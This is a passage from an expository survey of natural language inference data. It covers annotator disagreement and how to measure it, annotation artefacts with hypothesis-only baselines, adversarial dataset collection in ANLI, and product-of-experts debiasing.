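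- The judge labels $p$ and $e$ together as entailing $h$.
- The judge does not label $p$ and $e$ as contradicting each other.

Adding a premise cannot remove a strict contradiction between two sentences, as long as their words keep the same meaning and reference. So if an explanation reconciles two sentences, either they were compatible all along or at least one word did not refer to what the reader had supposed.

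One premise describes people in a cave who cooked all their food in "a single large clay pot", and the hypothesis is that they used multiple pots. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 13 models tested, generated an explanation in which the pot wore out and was replaced several times, so that the premise describes one moment and the hypothesis a longer period. In another pair, the price of preprints is a few cents in the premise and as much as $5 in the hypothesis. The model's suggested explanation was that the higher price was for a bundle of about 100.

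Annotators who label a sentence pair with no surrounding text and nobody to ask have to imagine the rest of the situation. They usually choose "contradiction" when they can't think of a likely situation in which both sentences are true, and people differ in the situations they think of. Chan and colleagues started from 275 MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI whose most common label was contradiction. On average, only 62% of the 100 annotators had chosen that label, and no pair was unanimous. The more annotators had chosen it, the less often models managed to explain the contradiction away.

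Gemma 4 31B, the judge, labeled 195 of these pairs contradictions. By its verdicts, GPT-5.6 Sol reconciled 62.6% of them when it reasoned before answering and 62.1% when it didn't, while the smallest Qwen 3.5 model reconciled 16.4% and 11.3%. The judge may have been somewhat lenient. Two of the researchers rated 104 explanations and agreed with each other on 79. Among those 79, they rejected 43% of the explanations the judge accepted.

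## When annotators disagree

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) discuss a MultiNLI pair about what is probably a baseball stadium. The speaker in the premise complains that the place isn't large enough and adds that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the five annotators chose entailment, the gold label, presumably because the speaker finds the place too small. The other two chose contradiction, presumably because 40,000 is a lot of people.

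By contrast, all five annotators labelled SNLI's pair about the race car and the lonely road a contradiction. The two pairs count the same in an accuracy score. A system that answers "contradiction" about the stadium, as two people in five did, gets no more credit than one that answers "entailment" about the race car, as nobody did.

Five votes are a poor guide to the majority opinion when readers are closely divided. If 60% of readers would choose entailment for a pair and 40% would choose contradiction, contradiction would win about 32% of votes among five randomly chosen readers. With a 95% to 5% split, the less popular label would win only about one in 900 such votes.

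A 3–2 vote among annotators may mean that someone misread the sentences, or that careful readers understand them differently. Researchers call the second kind of disagreement human label variation.

### Fifty ratings for each pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether more votes would settle such pairs. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the second RTE challenge, and showed each pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk. People moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of choosing a label, and used the middle for hypotheses that the premise left open. The researchers then removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

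If people disagree only because of random error, the ratings for a pair should form one bell curve around the right answer, wider for harder pairs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then checked which model better predicted the ratings they had set aside.

Most pairs needed only one curve, but for about 20% of them the second model fitted a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves usually made better predictions, so the extra curves were not just accidents of the sample. Raters split, for instance, over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and over whether something a person "confesses" must be true. Collecting more ratings on pairs like these measures the split more precisely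 but does not produce agreement.

The 20% figure may somewhat overestimate how often readers split into two camps. Ratings can pile up at one end of the slider, and two bell curves may fit the resulting lopsided distribution better than one, even if there is only one camp.

### ChaosNLI: a hundred labels for each pair

For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 annotations for each pair, using the same three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI's. The most common new label differed from the original gold label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs.

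These percentages do not apply to all of SNLI and MultiNLI, because Nie and colleagues chose only pairs whose gold label had received exactly three of the five original votes. The changed labels make up 3.8% of SNLI's full development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's. These two figures would be a little higher if relabelling also overturned some 4–1 votes.

Nor do the changes show that the original annotators were careless. Suppose that only two labels are in contention and that a share $m$ of readers prefers the less popular one. If five random readers split 3–2, the probability that the less popular label won is

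$$\frac{m^3(1-m)^2}{m^3(1-m)^2 + (1-m)^3m^2} = m$$

In Jiang and de Marneffe's sample of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs, the most common label received about 65 of the 100 votes on average. Since about 35% of votes went to other labels, chance alone would overturn roughly a third of the original labels, which is close to the share that was overturned.

Chance can produce a gold label that hardly anyone supports. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three for entailment and two for neutral, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. If 7% of readers prefer entailment, it will get three or more of five votes about 0.3% of the time. A development set of 10,000 pairs is likely to contain a few such labels, and ChaosNLI's selection rule would include them.

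Careless voting probably explains little of the remaining disagreement. Annotators had to complete a training round and pass a test, which about 40% of applicants failed. About one in ten of the pairs they later labeled was a check with a known, nearly unanimous answer, and Nie and colleagues blocked 14% of workers for poor accuracy. This screening may have removed some people who understood the sentences but used the labels in unusual ways. If so, ChaosNLI understates how much ordinary readers disagree.

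A separate group of 100 people also labeled 200 pairs from SNLI and 200 from MultiNLI. Their most common label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MultiNLI pairs. When opinion is almost evenly divided, the most common label can differ even between groups of 100, though the overall proportions of votes were very similar in the two groups.

### Entropy and divergence

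Entropy measures how divided a vote is. If $p_i$ is the share of votes for label $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where a label with no votes adds nothing. A 5–0 vote has an entropy of 0. For the stadium pair, the calculation is

$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97$$

| Votes | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 |
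| 3–1–1 | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 1.52 |
| Equal thirds | 1.58 |

Entropy doesn't depend on which labels received the votes. A 3–2 split between entailment and neutral has the same entropy as the stadium pair's split between entailment and contradiction, although only the stadium pair's annotators gave opposite answers.

Comparing how two groups voted requires a measure other than entropy. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, give an example of a pair that two groups of four people labelled. The premise says that an author began with some hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One group voted three to one for contradiction over neutral, and the other voted three to one for neutral over contradiction. Both votes have an entropy of 0.81, even though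 the groups favoured different labels.

Jensen–Shannon divergence captures this difference. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two sets of vote shares, and let $m$ now stand for their average. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Here the shares for neutral and contradiction are $p = (0.25, 0.75)$ and $q = (0.75, 0.25)$, so $m = (0.5, 0.5)$. The first sum is

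$$0.25\log_2 0.5 + 0.75\log_2 1.5 \approx -0.25 + 0.44 = 0.19$$

The second sum is the same, so the divergence is about 0.19. It would be 0 if the groups had voted identically and 1 if they had no label in common.

Such a difference means little with only four people in a group, because two groups of four drawn at random from an evenly divided population would differ at least this much about 29% of the time. Some papers report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be 0.43 here. The average distance between Nie and colleagues' two groups of 100 was only 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI. Researchers can use the same measures to compare a model's probabilities with human votes.

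When five annotators all choose the same label, a larger group may still disagree. Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs whose original votes were unanimous. The average entropy of the new labels, a measure of disagreement, was a little under 40% of the average for ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs for anything that could lead readers to different labels. They found ten causes, which lie in the sentences, the instructions or the annotators' habits. The table lists votes in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, and its last column counts the pairs with each cause. A pair can have more than one cause.

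| Source | Cause | Premise | Hypothesis | Votes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Word meaning | Technological advances generally come in waves | Advances in electronics come in waves | 82, 17, 1 | 124 |
| Sentences | Implicature | A park received Corbett's name after India became independent | The park used to be named after Corbett | 36, 34, 30 | 24 |
| Sentences | Presupposition | What changed? | Nothing changed | 4, 76, 20 | 12 |
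| Sentences | Probable inference | The speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods | Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63, 35, 2 | 165 |
| Sentences | Fragment or typo | profit rather | Our profit has not been good | 3, 90, 7 | 22 |
| Instructions | Shared reference | Jahangir's wife built this for her father, a Mughal Prime Minister | Jahangir served as Mughal Prime Minister | 24, 45, 31 | 75 |
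| Instructions | Time | Co-requesters cannot restrict a product's release after it is issued | They cannot restrict the timing of the release | 90, 8, 2 | 12 |
| Instructions | Question as hypothesis | Do you have small kids? | Do you have any children? | 65, 33, 2 | 15 |
| Annotators | Ignoring a small addition | 58% of the company's beds lie empty | 58% of its beds are empty, said the report | 97, 3, 0 | 51 |
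| Annotators | High word overlap | In the mouths of the townsfolk, it sounds convincing | The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 68, 27, 5 | 8 |

The park pair combines three causes of disagreement. "Used to" suggests that the park no longer has that name, which is an implicature and depends on the particular words used. The label also depends on whether the hypothesis is about the present or the park's early history.

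Questions are neither true nor false, but one question can be said to entail another if every answer to the first also answers the second. "Do you have small kids?" roughly fits that definition. There is no accepted definition of contradiction between questions, however. Given the premise "Where is art?" and the hypothesis "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction.

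Annotators sometimes agree even when a pair contains a possible cause of disagreement. In four of the ten examples in the table, at least 80 annotators chose the same label. The same was true of 25% of all pairs with small additions, but of none of the 12 pairs involving presupposition.

Annotators can also split the same way on two pairs for different reasons. In the Sir James pair, each reader may think it likely but not certain that a nod means agreement, and those who require less certainty choose entailment. In the park pair, readers may be quite certain of their answers but have different times in mind. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the share of entailment votes could represent one person's degree of belief for the Sir James pair, but not for pairs where people interpret the sentences differently.

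They inferred these causes from the sentences alone, without a record of what the annotators were thinking. Judgements about causes also vary between researchers. Their analysis counted shared reference as a cause in 75 of 450 pairs (17%), while the RefNLI paper reports ambiguous reference in nearly half of the ChaosNLI pairs it examined.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' explanations to separate mistakes from real variation in labels. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs. They could choose more than one label and wrote a sentence to justify each choice. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label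 counts as an error if no annotator who chose it for that pair still accepted their own explanation.

The premise of one pair is that little effort went into converting local people to Christianity, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator chose both contradiction and entailment, and justified entailment by saying that the speaker "does not understand". That explanation seems to belong to another pair, and all four annotators later rejected it, so the entailment label is an error.

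In the pair about the price of preprints, one annotator chose contradiction because the premise gives a price of 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but rejected this reason in the second round. That rejection makes the label an error by Weber-Genzel and colleagues' definition. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason, so the label would be valid if they decided by majority vote.

The annotators originally gave the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each label once per pair. By the definition above, 129 of these (15%) were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Keeping only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69. Some rise is expected, because the filter removes disputed labels. After the errors were removed, pairs still had 1.5 labels on average, down from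 1.76, so mistakes account for only part of the disagreement.

The method can count a valid label as an error, because annotators may give up a defensible reading after seeing three explanations against it. It can also count an error as valid if an annotator misreads the sentence the same way twice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses *VariErr*'s two rounds to separate how difficult a pair is from lasting differences between annotators.

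Explanations can also reveal disagreement about what the labels mean. In the pair about the author's hunches, one person chose neutral because the premise doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. Another noticed the same gap but chose contradiction, writing, "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic". The second person may have thought that a statement without support counts as false, which is a misunderstanding of the task rather than a different reading of the sentences. The label options in that study were "true", "either" and "false", which may have encouraged this.

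Hong and colleagues sorted the explanations from that study and from *VariErr* into eight kinds of reasoning. When all four *VariErr* annotators chose the same label, 76% of explanation pairs used the same kind of reasoning, compared with 62% in the other study. Annotators can therefore choose the same label for different reasons, which matters if the label is supposed to test reasoning.

Annotators also had different habits. In *VariErr*, one annotator chose neutral nearly 60% of the time and another 44%. In the other study, one annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. If only a few people label a dataset, its gold labels depend partly on which annotators were chosen.

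### Does more context settle the question?

Many of the causes in the table look like missing context. If readers knew which stadium the speaker meant, or when someone wrote the sentence about the park, they might agree. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related word to make the hypothesis. They showed some people only the two words, others both sentences, and others the hypothesis with the whole paragraph around the premise.

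Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people agreed that boating may or may not involve a picnic. After reading about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the picnic was ruled out and a smaller group thought it was still possible. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default interpretations of isolated words, while a paragraph gives them more information to interpret differently.

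Longer texts may also increase the variance by making raters tired or careless. Random carelessness shouldn't produce two distinct groups, but the evidence for two groups was no stronger with paragraphs than with sentences, so the results don't rule out carelessness. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a paragraph of context reduces disagreement, but weaker reason to think that the added context increases it.

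Annotators in one study did not agree more when they saw the photo that an SNLI caption describes, though it should have helped. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) chose 225 SNLI pairs with the gold label neutral and had the same five people judge each hypothesis, first against the caption and later against the photo. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85. Average entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photos, a difference that could be due to chance.

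The photos changed the majority label for 51% of the pairs, and for 27 pairs all five people switched together from one label to another. A photo can settle what the caption leaves open, but it also shows details that people interpret differently. In 157 of the 850 pairs of explanations that the researchers compared, the annotator kept the same label but changed the reason for it.

People were also fairly sure of their answers when they disagreed. On a scale from 1 to 6, average confidence in the caption task was 5.39 for unanimous pairs and 4.67 for 3–2 splits. This suggests that in many split votes, people held different views with some confidence rather than guessing. The sample limits how far these results apply, because Riedler and colleagues chose only neutral pairs and balanced them by the labels that an earlier dataset gave for the photos. Most annotators were also not native English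 speakers.

### Negation, quantifiers and a misleading sample

Words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only" create positions that are not upward monotone. If inferences in these positions are hard to follow, annotators should disagree more about hypotheses that contain such words. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) used a program to search all 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses in ChaosNLI for these words and found them in 555.

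These hypotheses did have somewhat higher entropy. A random hypothesis with such a word has higher entropy than a random one without about 64% of the time. But grouping the hypotheses by monotonicity explained less than 4% of the variation in entropy. Part of the difference came from combining two datasets, because SNLI's hypotheses contain few of these words and drew less disagreement from annotators in general.

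The program also made mistakes. It treated "little" in "scare little children" as a quantifier, as in "little hope". When Choi checked a sample by hand, about 11% of the flagged hypotheses contained none of the words the program was meant to detect. Random errors of this kind would hide a real difference, but if the errors fell mostly on the more disputed pairs, the true difference could be negligible.

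Choi then repeated the comparison on nearly 30,000 pairs from the full SNLI and MultiNLI development sets, in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, and the pattern disappeared. In all seven comparisons, hypotheses with these words had slightly more agreement, but every difference was smaller than the minimum Choi had set in advance as meaningful. In one half of MultiNLI's development set, the words appeared in 35.0% of hypotheses whose label was unanimous and 30.8% of those whose label received three of five votes.

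The two studies measured disagreement with different numbers of votes, 100 and five, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. Still, a pattern found among pairs on which five annotators had already disagreed evidently may not hold for NLI pairs in general. Jiang and de Marneffe's counts and the error rate in *VariErr* may not generalize either, because both come from ChaosNLI's pairs.

### Alternatives to a single gold label

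Researchers have proposed several ways to replace or improve the majority label. Each keeps some information that the vote discards.

| Method | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Label distribution | The share of people who choose each label | Whether individuals are unsure or hold different views |
| Probability rating | How likely each person thinks the hypothesis is | Separate camps, if one averages the ratings |
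| Set of admissible labels | Which labels have a reasonable defence | How many people support each one |
| Clearer instructions | What follows under a stated rule | How people interpret the texts without the rule |

A label distribution is the simplest extension because it only requires more votes, and Nie and colleagues recommend testing models against it. But they paid up to about 5 cents a label, so 100 labels for every pair in SNLI would cost up to $2.9 million. Their instructions also told unsure annotators to pick the best category, so a 50–50 vote could come from 100 undecided people or from two groups of 50 who were certain of different labels. The distribution also includes mistakes along with real variation.

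Probability ratings let a single annotator express doubt. Uncertain NLI, a 2019 proposal, replaces the three labels with a rating of how probable the hypothesis is given the premise. This suits the Sir James pair. But an average rating of 50% could mean that everyone thinks the hypothesis is as likely as not, or that half are sure it is true and half are sure it is false. Keeping every rating, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did, avoids this problem.

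The right slider position is also unclear when the premise gives no information about the hypothesis. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski instruct raters to put the slider in the middle for the hypothesis that a woman on a beach has brown hair. But a rater estimating probability could reasonably move it to one side based on how common brown hair is.

A set of admissible labels allows both answers to the stadium pair. Jiang and de Marneffe built such sets from ChaosNLI by including every label with at least 20 of the 100 votes. They left out pairs whose top label had between 60 and 80 votes, since it was unclear whether these counted as disagreement. Any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. If those pairs had been kept, a 79–21 vote would have given two labels and an 81–19 vote only one. For AmbiEnt, the dataset of ambiguous pairs, linguists instead wrote out the reading behind each label. This takes more work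 but shows why both labels are acceptable.

Jiang and de Marneffe also tried adding a fourth label, "Complicated", for all disputed pairs. The encoder they trained did worse on this label than on the three ordinary ones, perhaps because disputed pairs have so little in common. The label also doesn't show which answers annotators disagreed on.

Dataset designers can write clearer instructions to prevent disagreement instead of recording it. They could specify that both texts describe the same people at the same time, that questions cannot be hypotheses, and whether likely inferences count. Such rules would not settle whether 40,000 is "many" for a stadium. They would also make the labels less informative about how people read without instructions.

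### Is disagreement information or a fault in the instructions?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski think NLI should model the inferences people make in daily life, much as Manning argued in 2006. On that view, if readers split into two camps on a fifth of pairs, a system that predicts only the larger camp's answer has learned only part of the task. A writing assistant, for example, would be more useful if it could predict when many readers will take a sentence differently from how its writer intended.

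Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that datasets should preserve human label variation for its own sake because it expresses the diversity of human values. They want to reduce mistakes by training annotators and improving guidelines, but say genuine variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". They focus mainly on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, where values clearly matter. The argument is less persuasive for NLI, because a question such as whether the Mughal Prime Minister was Jahangir or his father-in-law doesn't involve anyone's values.

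Pairs like that one support blaming the instructions, because a rule about shared reference would remove the disagreement without losing anything of interest. In Choi's second study, only 13.5% of the labels Choi first assigned to hypotheses by hand, without written guidelines, matched the program's. In a later round on new hypotheses, with guidelines that specified what to look for, 87.5% matched. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* explains that in the first round Choi had labelled the direction of the inference from the premise rather than the presence of certain words. The mismatch was therefore not due to variation in how people understand monotonicity.

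How much disagreement better instructions could remove depends largely on how one classifies probable inferences. Jiang and de Marneffe identified 508 causes of disagreement in ChaosNLI pairs and classed 102 of them (20%) as gaps in the instructions. They classed another 165, the probable inferences, as uncertainty in the sentences. But instructions could specify how probable an inference must be to count as entailment, and including these cases raises the share to 53%.

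Annotators who followed a strict standard would label the Sir James pair neutral, but some participants in the Gothenburg pilot study may not have followed a similar rule. A standard of "very probable" would resolve less of the disagreement, since people would still disagree about how probable it is that a nod means agreement.

The experiments with paragraphs and photos gave people more information about the situation but didn't tell them how to use the labels, so they aren't evidence against better instructions. A direct test would have two groups label ChaosNLI's pairs, one with the original instructions and one with explicit rules on reference, time and probable inferences. Any disagreement remaining in the second group would be a better measure of how differently people understand language.

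Each explanation fits only some pairs. The meaning of "many" depends on how speakers use the word, so if they disagree about it, the disagreement is part of the meaning and a label distribution describes it well. But when people conclude that some roses fade quickly because some flowers do, they are making a mistake, and the distribution only records how common it is. For researchers to tell these cases apart, a dataset has to include annotators' reasons as well as their labels. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting opinions. An NLI dataset could likewise keep one gold label for scoring and publish every annotator's label and explanation beside it.

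## How a model can guess the label without reasoning

Three SNLI hypotheses share one premise: "There are at least three people on a loading dock" (entailment), "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" (neutral) and "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" (contradiction). Someone who has read a few hundred SNLI pairs could probably assign these labels without seeing the premise, because the first hypothesis is vague, the second adds a motive and the third contains "not".

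Annotators can agree on a label for good reasons even when a program can find the same label by reading only one of the two sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call the patterns that let a program do this "annotation artefacts".

### How writing to order leaves clues

SNLI's and MultiNLI's workers had to write one hypothesis for each label, and many apparently settled on quick ways of doing it.

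| Label | Quick way to write a hypothesis | Words that often give it away in SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Make the premise vaguer | animal, instrument, outdoors, least |
| Neutral | Add a plausible detail | tall, sad, first, favorite, because |
| Contradiction | Deny the premise or change the activity | nobody, no, sleeping, cat |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" is common in contradictions because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, since adding a detail takes words. Some workers seem to have written entailments just by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

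SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers imitated the sample hypotheses, which were about animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $l$:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

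The label was contradiction for 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and for all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". No single word lets a model label many examples, though. Of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of SNLI's contradictions, none appears in more than 3.2% of them, so a classifier has to combine many weak clues.

### The hypothesis-only results of 2018

To measure how well these clues alone predict the label, both groups trained classifiers that never saw a premise. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple one that counts words and two-word phrases. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, 53.9% of MultiNLI's matched pairs and 52.3% of its mismatched pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Poliak and colleagues tested a neural network on ten datasets, and on six of them it scored higher than always choosing the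 most common label would have.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis alone | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Workers wrote them for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions and their answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

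The SPR result beat the best published system that used both texts, which had scored 80.6%. Crowdworkers' habits can't explain this, because a program wrote the sentences. They include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label without a premise. In another dataset, a program had swapped words for supposed paraphrases, and bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". The classifier seems to have learned that bad grammar means "not entailed". A hypothesis-only score can reflect writers' habits, ordinary knowledge or faults in the data, and one has to inspect the sentences to find out which.

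Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which their classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. DIIN, the best of three NLI models they tested, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The drop is consistent with that, but 72.7% is still more than double what guessing would give, even though the hypothesis-only classifier got all of these pairs wrong. Hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as a doubtful gold label.

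Deleting the easy pairs wouldn't fix the dataset. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, the word would remain only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue for those labels. Deleting easy pairs would also remove good examples. A model ought to learn that a dog is an animal, even if the word "animal" gives the label away.

### When language models write the hypotheses

Language models are cheaper than crowdworkers, but the hypotheses they write can make the label easier to guess. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B a third of SNLI's training premises and nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers received. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the three resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the matching part of SNLI.

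The word "swimming" occurs 16,281 times in the training hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, and 92% of those uses are in contradictions, so roughly a third of all its contradictions contain the word. Mistral wrote "There" 16,707 times, almost always in an entailment, perhaps because the sample entailment in the prompt begins with it. Ten well-chosen words were enough to predict the label with over 60% accuracy on each of the three datasets.

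The clues in GPT-4's hypotheses also resemble those left by human writers. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI's own. Checking that labels are correct evidently does not catch these artefacts. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of the labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI.

Part of the repetition may come from the set-up. Each model answered one premise at a time, with no record that it had already used the swimming pool. Including earlier answers in the prompt might reduce the repetition, but Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt.

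A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two language models that saw only the hypothesis. It concludes that the data are robust against simple artefacts because random guessing would score 33.3%. But "neutral" is the reasonable answer when there is no premise, and always giving the same label yields an average F1 of about 17% if the three labels are equally common. A model that has only been prompted also hasn't trained on the dataset's hypotheses, as the 2018 classifiers had, so it has had no chance to learn the dataset's clues.

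### ANLI: writing to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to keep these clues out of their dataset, ANLI, while collecting it. A worker reads a short passage and a target label, writes a hypothesis, and immediately sees the probability a model gives each label. If the model predicts the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model predicts a different label, two other people check the target label, and if they disagree, a third decides. The development and test sets contain only pairs that fooled the model and passed this check.

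In one pair, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The correct label is entailment, but the model answered "neutral". The worker thought the word "believed" might have made the hypothesis look uncertain.

After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new pairs to the training data and built a stronger opponent.

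| Round | Model to fool | Passages | Average tries | Hypotheses that fooled it and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 3.4 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa models, with fact-checking pairs and round 1 added | Wikipedia | 6.4 | 8.1% |
| 3 | RoBERTa models, with round 2 added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to guides | 6.4 | 8.6% |

Clues from the older datasets don't help on ANLI. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds, which is chance or a little below. But ANLI has its own clues, and the hypothesis-only scores rose to 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% when the training data included ANLI. RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% when it was also given the passages, so the passages added less than three points in the last two rounds.

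Nie and colleagues conclude from this that the tests are extremely hard, and they acknowledge that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses. Their method probably creates some of that bias. A worker who learns that the model labels hypotheses containing "not" as contradictions has a reason to use "not" in an entailed hypothesis, which can make the word a clue for entailment. Deleting contradiction pairs that contain "no" would similarly make "no" a clue for the other labels.

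### Training against a biased model

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the training. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a deliberately limited model that can use only the known clue. They then train the main model together with it, as a product of experts. If $b$ is the limited model's probabilities for the labels and $p$ the main model's, training adjusts only the main model, to improve the combined prediction

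$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

which amounts to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling. At test time, the main model works alone.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping" and the limited model gives contradiction 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. If the main model gives every label one-third, the normalised product is also 0.90 for contradiction. When contradiction is the right label, the training loss is $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$, compared with 1.10 if the main model were trained alone, so the main model has little left to learn from the example. But if the premise says that everyone is wide awake, the right label is entailment and the loss is $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. For entailment to win, the main model has to give it more than 18 times the probability of contradiction, and only the premise contains evidence for doing so.

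The justification comes from Bayes' rule. Let $x^b$ be the clue and $x^{-b}$ everything else in the pair. If the two are independent once the label $c$ is known, then

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^{b})}{p(c)}$$

The limited model supplies the second factor. This pushes the main model towards the first, which doesn't use the clue. The independence assumption often fails. In an artificial test where the assumption failed, the main model overcorrected and gave the clue's label an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it 33%. To address this, Clark and colleagues let the main model learn how much weight to give the limited model's prediction on each pair.

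The gains on real NLI data were modest. With a limited model that saw only how the two sentences' words matched, BERT's score on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while its MultiNLI score fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which gives less weight to training pairs that the limited model gets right, did better on both tests, scoring 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI. Both methods need someone to identify the shortcut first. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using an ordinary weak model as the limited one and letting it learn whatever shortcuts are in the data.

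*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that its training method reduced a small encoder's agreement with a hypothesis-only model on SNLI from 49.85% to 45.00%, while accuracy barely changed, from 89.30% to 89.10%. Despite the title, the method reweights training pairs and doesn't multiply predictions. The result is hard to interpret because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The first figure can't be right for this comparison, since two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must agree on at least 46.8% of the pairs, which is more than the reported 45.00%. If the accuracy is 45.8%, a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on the 45.8% of pairs that the hypothesis-only model gets right. The reported agreement is close to that, which is encouraging, but a model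 that makes mistakes could reach the same figure by chance.

### Eight language models with the nouns removed

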